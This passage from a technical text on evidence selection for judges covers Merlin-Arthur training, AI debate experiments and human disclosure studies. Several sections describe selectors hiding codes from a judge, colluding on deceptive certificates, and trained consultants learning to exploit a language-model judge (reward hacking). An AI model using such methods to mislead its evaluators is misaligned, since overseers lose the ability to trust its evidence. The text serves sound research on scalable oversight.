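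A code can also leave out the variable that determines how to interpret the others. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, one variable determines which of two formulas produces the label. A joint selector can omit that variable because the predictor can infer which formula applies from which inputs are shown. The joint methods selected the variable in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. The paper's medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A high level makes heart imaging the relevant evidence, and a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A judge that always received the right kind of scan might never see the troponin result.

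One check is to train a new judge on the selected items and see whether it does equally well. ROAR, a method for testing explanations, does something similar by retraining a predictor on masked inputs. Retraining solves the coverage problem, since the new judge is trained and tested on the same kind of sets, but it also lets the judge learn the code, which is a regular pattern in the selected data. In the photographs, the new judge would learn that the sea always goes with boats and score 100%. EVAL-X can expose the code because it has never trained on the selector's choices.

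A code may not reduce accuracy if the same selector always supplies the evidence. But an advocate who discovers the code can show the judge the sky from a photograph of a boat and get the answer "island".

### Selectors with opposed aims

Wäldchen and colleagues make this attack part of the training. Their judge, Arthur, receives items from one of two selectors without being told which. Merlin selects items to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects items to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur may also answer "don't know". In the boat example, Morgana first exploits the code by showing the sky from boat photographs. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. After that, Merlin can succeed only by showing something that Morgana cannot find in an island photograph, such as the boat.

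Two measurements describe the result. *Completeness* is the probability that Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's items. *Soundness* is the probability that Arthur does not name the wrong class from Morgana's items, so "don't know" counts as a success. Both have to be high, since an Arthur that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness and no completeness. Wäldchen and colleagues put more than half the weight in the training objective on soundness.

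The running example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose Merlin and Morgana each see all 20 items and know whether the claim is true, and Arthur gives a verdict only if every item shown favours the same side. The one-advocate figures in the earlier table then give both measurements.

| Items required, all on one side | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 75.5% |
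| 12 | 59.6% | 94.3% |

With five items of evidence, Merlin nearly always succeeds, but so does Morgana. Training cannot fix this, because five items of this strength are not enough to separate true claims from false ones when both selectors have 20 to choose from. Arthur can ask for more evidence, but he will then give no verdict more often.

When completeness and soundness are both high, they do say something about Merlin's items. Let *E* be the set of cases in which Arthur fails, either because Merlin's items do not lead to the correct class or because Morgana's lead to the wrong one. For a given Merlin *M*, define

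$$\epsilon_M=\min_{\text{Arthur}}\;\max_{\text{Morgana}}\;P(x\in E)$$

This is the failure rate of the best possible Arthur against the best possible Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues' min-max theorem states that there is a set of cases *D*′, with probability at least 1 − ε_M, on which Merlin's items determine the class completely:

$$P(D')\ge 1-\epsilon_M,\qquad H\big(\text{class}\mid \text{Merlin's items}\big)=0\ \text{ on } D'$$

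*H* is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. The proof removes the failures. Suppose two remaining cases belonged to different classes, but both contained the items Merlin shows for the first. Morgana could then fool Arthur by showing those items for the second, so the second would be a failure and the proof would already have removed it.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, because the removed cases may be the ones that made the items uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 imaginary pictures. One class contains six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six fruits. The other contains six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two six-item pictures, a failure rate of 1/7. Yet each fish appears in two pictures,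 one from each class, so seeing a particular fish leaves the two classes equally likely. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur would fail on only 1% of pictures, and each item would still be uninformative on its own.

*Asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures this problem. It compares how strongly a group of items tends to appear together in each of the two classes. In the class with single fish, each fish appears in one sixth of the pictures that contain any fish. In the other class, only one picture contains fish, and every fish appears in it, so the fraction is one. The ratio of the two fractions is 6, and κ is the largest average ratio that any group of items produces.

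Wäldchen and colleagues include κ in a bound on *precision*, the average probability that another case containing Merlin's items belongs to the same class. Let ε_c and ε_s be the failure rates for completeness and soundness in the worse of the two classes, and *B* the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. Let α compare Morgana's success with Merlin's on cases where Morgana could use items that work for Merlin. Then

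$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

The bound guarantees a precision of 98% if κ is 1, 90% if κ is 10, and 49% if κ is 100, assuming equal classes, an equally skilled Morgana and failure rates of 1%. Making Morgana half as successful has the same effect as doubling κ. Soundness therefore means little unless the adversary used to test it is about as capable as the selector it imitates.

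Nobody can yet estimate κ well for complicated data. It cannot exceed the number of different sets that a selector could show from one case, but for five items out of 20 that limit is 15,504, which is far too high to help. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) offers some reassurance about the case where Merlin and Arthur collude to use items that are as uninformative as possible while keeping completeness and soundness high. It proves that finding the best way to do this is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Under a further conjecture about finding dense parts of graphs, no efficient method can guarantee a result within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the best deception, where *m* is the number of sets that could be shown.

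That factor grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 10 for 100 million possible sets. Wäldchen also stresses that the result concerns the hardest cases, and that neural networks routinely perform classification even though it is NP-hard in the worst case. The result makes deliberate use of a high κ less likely but does not rule it out.

Wäldchen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with census data. They trained a classifier to accept only men, based on one item of data about each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the training required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty stopped that but reduced accuracy to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated successfully.

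The method was hard to apply to large images until selectors could choose concepts instead of pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) first uses a separate model to convert each image into scores for recognisable concepts, such as a small metal sphere. Merlin and Morgana then choose 12 concepts to show for artificial scenes, or 32 for photographs.

| Images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
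|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% |

Soundness alone is a poor measure, because in the pixel experiment on CIFAR-100 Arthur was almost never fooled but also almost never right. Some of the improvement on photographs presumably comes from the pretrained concept model, since an ordinary classifier using similar concepts reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1k, a conventional network that saw the whole image reached 76.0%, which was better than the concept version. The soundness figures apply only to the Morgana in the experiment, and a stronger one might find more ways to fool Arthur. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data,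 and they use the theory as motivation without calculating the bound.

Adversarial training does not correct a misleading pattern that holds throughout the archive. Training against Morgana penalises reliance on a false clue only if the archive contains cases where the clue is wrong. Turan and colleagues trained on artificial scenes in which an irrelevant feature, such as the colour grey, went with one class, and tested on scenes without that link. When all the training scenes had the misleading link, their method scored 94.2% on the simpler dataset, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts. With 1% of clean scenes added, their method scored 97.1% and the ordinary classifier 94.8%.

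### Expecting selection that did not happen

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and read meaning into a choice that had none. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study robots that learn what people want by watching them. In one example, a robot sees a person walk along the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while someone trying to teach the robot always takes the grass. Starting from even odds, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, and one that expects teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

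Milli and Dragan call the ordinary behaviour *literal* and the teaching *pedagogic*, and use the same words for robots that expect each. They prove that whenever the person and the robot share the same goal, their results *U* have a fixed order:

$$U(\text{ped. person, ped. robot})\ge U(\text{ped. person, lit. robot})\ge U(\text{lit. person, lit. robot})\ge U(\text{lit. person, ped. robot})$$

The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. Therefore a robot that treats a pedagogic person as literal does at least as well as one that treats a literal person as pedagogic.

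They also tested the idea on recordings of 60 people moving through small grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some participants only collected points, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts a robot that relies on their teaching. Estimating how much each person taught made no difference.

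This is a good reason not to assume a helpful selector, but the theorem does not cover advocates, because its second inequality requires the person's choices to help a literal robot and an advocate's choices mislead a naive judge. In the running example, a designer could train the judge on correctly labelled sets from the advocate who shows up to five favourable items. The judge would learn to accept the claim only when all five are favourable. We can calculate its accuracy for both kinds of evidence.

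| Judge | Random evidence | Advocate's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random evidence | 68.3% | 50.2% |
| Trained on the advocate's evidence | 53.4% | 52.5% |

The naive judge paired with the advocate is now the worst combination, but training on the advocate's evidence is still the larger mistake if the evidence turns out to be random. Compared with training on random evidence, it raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when the advocate selects the evidence and lowers it by 14.9 when the evidence is random. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the advocate supplies more than about 86% of the evidence. The balance would differ if selected evidence kept more of its value, or if overconfidence did more harm than a wrong verdict.

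Training the judge on a mixture avoids having to choose between random and selected evidence. If half the sets are random and half come from the advocate, the best probability is 0.53 for five favourable items and 0.70 for four favourable items and one unfavourable. The second probability is higher because nine out of ten sets with one unfavourable item come from random draws, so the judge has learned to use a set's composition as a clue to how it was selected. An advocate who discovered this would start including one unfavourable item, and the designer would then have to add that strategy to the mixture. Training with a Morgana automates this process, but only for strategies that Morgana can find.

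### Judges trained on debates

Debate also sets two selectors against each other, but the judge sees the evidence from both at once. Wäldchen and colleagues show that their guarantee does not carry over to this setting. In their counterexample, each case is a pair of numbers, and every number appears once in each class, so one number alone doesn't indicate the class. The pair (3, 4) belongs to one class, while (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to the other. Merlin always shows the smaller number in the pair, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits everything shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3, and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). Morgana can show 3 or 4, but neither changes Arthur's answer. Arthur is always right, but only because of an arbitrary convention, and Morgana can't make it fail because Arthur always sees Merlin's number too.

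Designers have trained language-model judges on transcripts of real arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge could not read the stories being argued about. Before training, the model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the correct answer only half the time. After training, it was more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts held back for testing.

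The labels were verdicts and confidence levels from human judges, and about 10% of the verdicts were wrong. A model trained on such labels learns how people respond to selected evidence, including any failure to account for the selection. Labels based on the true answers would avoid this problem.

Calibrating the judge on the old transcripts did not show how it would respond to new speakers. After the judge's training had ended, Arnesen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, as a consultant to persuade it. At first, the judge sided with the new consultant only 36% of the time. They suspect this was partly because the judge had learned from humans and GPT-4, which would be a coverage error. Training the consultant against the judge raised the figure to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate. The consultant had apparently learned to exploit the first judge's habits, since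 its success carried over poorly to a different judge. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate. Training the debaters, by contrast, raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

Later work has mostly left the judge as it is and tried to improve the process around it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a frozen, weaker judge to reward debaters, and contrasts this with Lang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned the weaker supervisor on material from strong debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) trains neither side. On code and logic problems, it finds that a critic helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Three of five pairs of models met both conditions and improved significantly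 over consultancy. In the other two, the judge checked much less when a critic was present, and debate made no difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debaters trained with a weak judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge, and calls preventing this an open problem.

For most designers, the safest starting point is random subsets that match the size and composition of the sets advocates will show, because they teach the judge to interpret the items themselves correctly. Selected sets are worth adding when the labels are true and the designer has some evidence about how advocates select.

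| Training evidence | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, by coin toss | The judge cannot learn a code in the choice of items | Little practice on small or one-sided sets; full inference error |
| Random subsets, matched in size and composition | Also removes most coverage error | Full inference error |
| Sets from a cooperative selector trained with the judge | High accuracy while that selector supplies the evidence | Hidden codes, which retraining does not expose and an advocate can exploit |
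| Sets from Merlin and Morgana | Discourages codes that Morgana can exploit; measurable completeness and soundness | Depends on Morgana's skill and on κ; more answers of "don't know" |
| Labelled sets from one known advocate | Correct probabilities for that advocate's evidence | Large losses on random evidence; fails if the advocate changes strategy |
| Labelled mixture of random and selected sets | The judge can use a set's composition as a clue to its origin | Advocates can imitate the sets that look random |
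| Debate transcripts with human verdicts | Practice on realistic arguments; better calibration on similar ones | Copies human errors; new advocates can learn to exploit the judge |

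## Measuring the judge when advocates pick the evidence

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran the most direct test of a judge that learns from random evidence and then receives selected evidence. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw a whole image and revealed a few of its pixels to a judge, which had to identify the digit. The players chose the pixels but couldn't change them, so everything the judge saw was true.

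### The digit experiment

The judge is a small image-recognition network with two inputs: a map of which pixels are visible, and the brightness of those pixels, with zeros everywhere else. Irving and colleagues trained one judge on six pixels per image, with 30,000 batches of 128 images, and another on four, with 50,000 batches. They chose the pixels at random from those that weren't black, with a new draw each time. MNIST digits are white on black, so every visible pixel was part of the digit, and most of the information was in the pixels' positions. On random pixels from new images, the six-pixel judge was correct 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

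The judge then stayed fixed while the two players took turns revealing one pixel at a time, again only ones that weren't black. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for a wrong one. The judge's training didn't account for how the players chose pixels, so it was a naive judge.

Neither player was a trained network. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 continuations to the end of the game and scored the resulting pixels with the judge itself. It then played the pixel it had tried most often. To avoid overlooking pixels, the search gave each pixel *a* in position *s* a bonus

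$$U(s,a)=c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *N* counts how often the search has tried a pixel, *P* is one divided by the number of pixels that aren't black, and *c* is 1. The bonus for a pixel shrinks as the search tries it more often.

Irving and colleagues played the game in two versions. Without *precommitment*, the judge picks the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The liar can therefore choose which wrong digit to aim for based on its opponent's replies. With precommitment, the liar names a false digit before the first move, and the judge compares only the scores of the two claimed digits. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

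| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

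### What the numbers show

The main result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares a guess among ten digits with a choice between two, so blind guessing would score 10% on the first task and 50% on the second. But the honest player has to win nine of those two-way choices for each image. If the pixels were the same in all nine games, beating every wrong digit would be the same as picking the right digit out of ten. Precommitment helps because the honest player knows which digit to argue against and can choose different pixels for each game, revealing one set to refute an 8 and another to refute a 3.

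Counting the best of nine lies also lets the liar benefit from luck, because the search is partly random. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging three games per lie. Without averaging, the honest player's win rate was 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

Play without precommitment is a closer comparison, because the judge chooses among ten digits both times. When the players choose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rises from 59.4% on random pixels to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. These are gains of 15.0 and 11.5 percentage points. Precommitment, which holds the liar to one claim, adds another 14.5 and 25.5 points. With four pixels, it accounts for more than two thirds of the total improvement.

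The order of play also matters much more without precommitment. With four pixels, the honest player wins 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, barely better than with random pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the previous move. Some of the advantage may come from the limits of the search, which gives each player 10,000 tries per move. An average MNIST image has about 150 pixels that aren't black, so the last player in a six-pixel game has 145 options and can try each about 70 times. The first player has the same number of tries to search more than ten trillion possible games. With precommitment, the gap between the two orders falls to about three points.

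Even the closer comparison favors the debate, because a six-pixel game runs the judge about 60,000 times and the random baseline runs it only once. Someone with access to the whole image could average the judge's answers over thousands of random sets of pixels, which would probably score far above 59.4%. Irving and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their experiment can't show how much of the debate's advantage comes from the opposing players and how much comes from running the judge many times.

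In their announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues suggest that half-malicious evidence can be better than random evidence because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. This advantage for honest players depends on the kind of evidence. They don't have it in the running example, because even a false claim's pool has plenty of favourable items.

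In the digit experiment, the judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly, but the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 has them, so the pixels of a 5 rarely contradict it. The best way to refute the 8 would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but advocates may reveal only pixels that aren't black. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably caused the pattern. More generally, if advocates can show only what is present, a judge will be too ready to accept any hypothesis that predicts a lot of evidence. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, so evaluators should also report errors for each wrong answer.

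### A lone liar

The experiment doesn't measure the worst case, in which a liar picks every pixel, but it does limit how accurate the judge could be there. A lone liar with unlimited search succeeds whenever the judge would misread at least one possible set of pixels, so the judge's accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on random sets, which is 59.4% with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Its worst-case accuracy is probably close to zero, because an image with 150 usable pixels offers about 14 billion sets of six, and the judge misreads about 40% of random ones.

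Some later experiments include a lone dishonest selector, but with different judges. Wäldchen and colleagues let Morgana choose pixels from MNIST digits and show them to a judge they had trained against her. A closer equivalent for text is *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), which assigned each advocate one answer to a multiple-choice question about a passage. The advocate chose a single sentence to support that answer, and people answered the question from that sentence alone.

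| Questions | Sentence shown | People choose the advocate's answer: it is right | It is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, four options | None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| RACE, four options | Picked by a trained advocate | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| RACE, four options | Picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| DREAM, three options | None | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| DREAM, three options | Picked by a trained advocate | 77.3% | 36.3% |
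| DREAM, three options | Picked by a person | 84.9% | 33.5% |

Both sets of questions come from English exams for Chinese students. On RACE, showing people one true sentence nearly doubled the share who chose a particular wrong answer. A sentence supporting the right answer had a larger effect, which agrees with Irving and colleagues' suggestion that the truth is easier to support. But these judges were people with their own reading habits, and the advocates could show only one sentence. A judge trained on random evidence may be much easier to mislead when an advocate can search directly for evidence that misleads it.

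### A test with four conditions

A designer can measure the effect of selection by giving one fixed judge the same cases under four conditions: random evidence, evidence from an honest advocate, evidence from a dishonest advocate, and evidence from two opposed advocates. The judge should see the same number of items and choose among the same answers each time. Otherwise the results will mix the effect of selection with the effect of an easier question, as the headline MNIST result does.

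Applying the test to the naive judge in the running example gives a benchmark. Here the honest advocate always argues for the correct verdict and the dishonest advocate always argues for the wrong one. The opposed advocates take turns, and a coin toss decides who goes first. A confident error is a wrong verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of at least 0.88.

| Who picks the five items | Correct verdicts | Confident errors |
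|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | 68.3% | 1.0% |
| Honest advocate | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Dishonest advocate | 0.4% | 94.9% |
| Two opposed advocates | 50.2% | under 0.1% |

This judge is less accurate with opposed advocates than with random evidence, unlike the judge in the digit experiment. The player who goes first fills three of the five places and nearly always wins. But because the judge sees three items for one side and two for the other, it gives the winning side a probability of only 0.6. Opposition therefore almost eliminates the judge's confident errors, though it doesn't improve its accuracy.

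Results for the honest and dishonest conditions need to be reported separately. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a design used in many debate experiments, in which a single consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In the running example, that design would give an accuracy of 50.2%. The figure is correct, but it averages over honest consultants, with whom the judge is almost always right, and dishonest ones, with whom it is almost always wrong.

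With more than two possible answers, the designer must also choose which wrong answer the dishonest advocate supports. Choosing one at random measures the typical damage, while trying each one and keeping the most successful measures the worst case. Letting a lone advocate argue for any answer measures neither, because the easiest answer to support will often be the true one. For opposed advocates, Perez and colleagues describe a round robin that pits every pair of answers against each other and averages the judge's probabilities over the rounds. The advocates should commit to their answers before revealing any evidence, and each pair should compete in both orders.

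The test cases need wrong answers that an advocate could plausibly defend. In early trials on another set of questions, Perez and colleagues found that advocates could learn to convince the judge only when they had the correct answer. A judge tested on such a set would look very resistant to selection simply because advocates for wrong answers had no convincing evidence to select.

The designer needs to measure calibration as well as accuracy, because a judge that assigns 0.55 to a wrong answer does less harm than one that assigns 0.99. The designer can group verdicts by the probability the judge gave them, separately for each condition. The naive judge in the running example is perfectly calibrated on random evidence, far too confident with the dishonest advocate and not confident enough with the honest one. Pooling the conditions could make these errors cancel. The designer should set the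 threshold for a confident error before the test, based on the decision the judge will support. If the judge can answer "don't know", the designer should count those answers separately, as in Wäldchen and colleagues' measures of completeness and soundness.

### Separating inference error from coverage error

The drop in the judge's accuracy from random to selected evidence combines both kinds of error. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for splitting up such a drop. One of its examples is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% in Maryland.

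For a judge, let *P* be the distribution of random sets of evidence and *Q* the distribution of selected ones. Let *R*_P(*x*) and *R*_Q(*x*) be the judge's error rates on a set *x* when it arises at random and when an advocate picks it. The method also needs a shared distribution *S*, which gives the most weight to sets that are common under both. The increase in error is then

$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

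The first term is large if the kinds of set that occur under both conditions are harder than the average random set. The middle term measures how much more often the judge is wrong about the same set when an advocate picked it than when it was drawn at random, so it corresponds to inference error. Coverage error would appear in the last term, which is large if the judge does badly on sets that advocates often show but random draws rarely produce.

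To estimate *S*, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of random and selected sets, and π is the probability it assigns to a set being selected, then each random set gets weight π and each selected set gets weight 1 − π. Sets that clearly belong to one group therefore count for little.

The match with the two kinds of error is only approximate, however. In the running example with the advocate who always argues for the claim, the naive judge's error rate rises by 18.1 percentage points, and the three terms are −14.1, +46.6 and −14.5. The last term is negative even though the judge has no coverage error, because *S* gives a lot of weight to sets with one or two unfavourable items, and the judge is almost always wrong when this advocate shows such a set.

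Calibration gives a cleaner check. A judge without coverage error is calibrated on random evidence of every kind, including random sets that happen to look selected. The designer can therefore weight the random sets by π and compare the judge's probabilities with the truth. Any mismatch is coverage error, because the naive reading of a random set is correct. If the judge passes this check but is miscalibrated on selected sets weighted by 1 − π, that miscalibration is inference error. The judge in the running example would be calibrated on the weighted random sets but not on the weighted selected sets.

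Neither check works for selected sets that random draws never resemble. The designer can sometimes generate random equivalents with the method used for one-sided training sets. If that fails, it is better to report the share of selected sets that had no equivalent than to assign their errors to one cause or the other.

### How strong to make the advocate

Testing with a weak advocate can make a bad judge look safe. Suppose the dishonest advocate in the running example draws random sets of five from the pool and shows the one that looks worst for the truth. The judge is right 68.3% of the time when the advocate draws one set, 12.9% with ten sets and 1.0% with 100. The designer should therefore vary the number of sets the advocate draws and plot accuracy against it. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number tested, the worst-case accuracy is lower than the last result.

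Small pools, like the one in the running example, allow a complete search. Wäldchen and colleagues note that a record with 14 entries has only 3,432 sets of seven. With larger pools, the honest and dishonest advocates should use the same search method and budget. In one of Wäldchen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, Merlin was a network that had to learn from the training images, while Morgana could search each test image directly. Merlin's disadvantage made the guaranteed quality of his evidence look worse than it was.

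Direct search against a model also finds sets that exploit its quirks. Perez and colleagues compared advocates that tried every sentence on a judge model with advocates that had learned to predict its reactions. On RACE, people chose the searching advocate's answer 38.4% of the time and the learned advocate's answer 42.0% of the time. They suggest that search sometimes finds sentences that sway the model but that people don't accept as evidence. A designer who will deploy the model as the judge should use direct search, since a real advocate may do so too. If the model stands in for human judges, evidence that also works on a second, unrelated model is a better guide to how people will react.

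### How many cases

The number of cases depends on how often two conditions lead to different outcomes. Suppose the judge sees each case under both conditions, and in a fraction *d* of cases it is right under one and wrong under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

cases. For a difference of five percentage points, this comes to about 310 cases if *d* is 10%, 630 if it is 20% and 940 if it is 30%. A pilot with 100 cases gives a rough idea of *d*. If each condition used different cases, the test would need about 1,370 for each condition to distinguish 70% from 65%, so reusing the cases usually saves a lot of work.

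These numbers are for one comparison. A designer who compares each of the three advocate conditions against random evidence can divide the significance level by three, which raises the number of cases by about a third. Measuring rare confident errors also takes more cases. If none occur in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate cases. Perez and colleagues collected five answers for each pairing of a question and an assigned answer, but their human test used only 100 questions from each dataset, so the gap between 38.4% and 42.0% may be chance. Testing on thousands of MNIST images can't measure how much the result depends on the one judge trained for each number of pixels. Training several judges from different random starting points would measure this.

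Judges of different ability may differ even more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that natural-language debates improved on a lone consultant only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A designer who later replaces the judge with a stronger or weaker model needs to test all four conditions again.

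## Testing whether people and language models allow for selection

A judge may know that an advocate chose the evidence and still give it too much weight. Experimenters can measure this error because they control the pool of evidence, the limit on what an advocate can show, and the true answer. They can calculate how much a judge should discount the evidence and compare that with how much the judge does discount it. Most of these experiments have tested people, while the tests of language models mostly measure related skills.

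### How far people discount selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested their model of selective disclosure on 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn 10% were As and 45% were Ds. A sender saw the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the treatment. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate answers, and senders earned more when the receiver stated a higher probability. Senders couldn't misreport a ball, and both players knew how many the sender had drawn.

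The best possible answer to any set of balls is the fraction of times the urn was red when senders showed that set. The table compares the receivers with someone who always gave this answer.

| Most balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Receivers' average excess over the best answer (percentage points) | Correlation with the truth: best answers | Correlation with the truth: receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
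| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers understood that good evidence is less impressive when it comes from a larger pool. When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of red at 82% on average, which is correct for a random ball. When the sender had drawn 50 and showed an A, they put it at 64%. But they made only about two thirds of the necessary adjustment. For sets that looked equally good, increasing the pool to 50 lowered their answers by 17 points when the sender could show one ball and by 28 points when the sender could show up to three. The best answers fell by 26 and 43 points.

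The remaining third matters because it added to ordinary noise. When senders chose three balls from 50, their choices still carried enough information for a correlation of 0.39 with the truth, but the receivers achieved only 0.15.

Some senders also made the receivers' task easier. In the treatment with three balls from 50, Farina and colleagues classed 17% of senders as averse to deception. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. If every sender with 50 balls had shown the best one, an A would have been almost uninformative, and the correct answer would have been 50% rather than the 64% receivers gave. People who have learned to read human advocates may therefore place too much trust in an automated one that always picks the most favourable items.

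Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, also found that people discount too little. In their experiment, a persuader, who was a person in some conditions and a robot in others, tried to get a decision-maker to approve a project. Decision-makers could still benefit from the persuader's manipulation, which fits the theory that selected evidence is sometimes more informative than random evidence. A designer therefore can't infer from a good overall result that a judge is allowing for selection properly.

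### What people infer from missing items

A judge faces a simpler problem when an advocate shows nothing, because no favourable evidence distracts from the omission. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) gave senders a secret number from 1 to 5, which they could report truthfully or withhold. Receivers then tried to guess the number accurately, while senders wanted them to guess high. Under full unravelling, senders would withhold only the 1s.

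In practice, senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s, 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Receivers who got no feedback responded to silence with an average guess of about 2.3. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, so receivers did lower their guesses, but not by enough. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.42 and the average hidden number was 2.62. Receivers made about 72% of the right adjustment from the uninformed guess of 5.5, close to the two thirds in the urn experiment.

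Jin and colleagues also asked receivers how often they thought senders had reported each number. When players switched roles at random and got no feedback, receivers estimated that senders reported 28% of 2s, but senders actually reported 43%. Receivers overestimated how often senders with middling numbers stayed silent, so silence seemed to them weaker evidence of a low number. Many of these receivers had also played the sender well, so people who know how to select evidence evidently don't always allow for selection by others.

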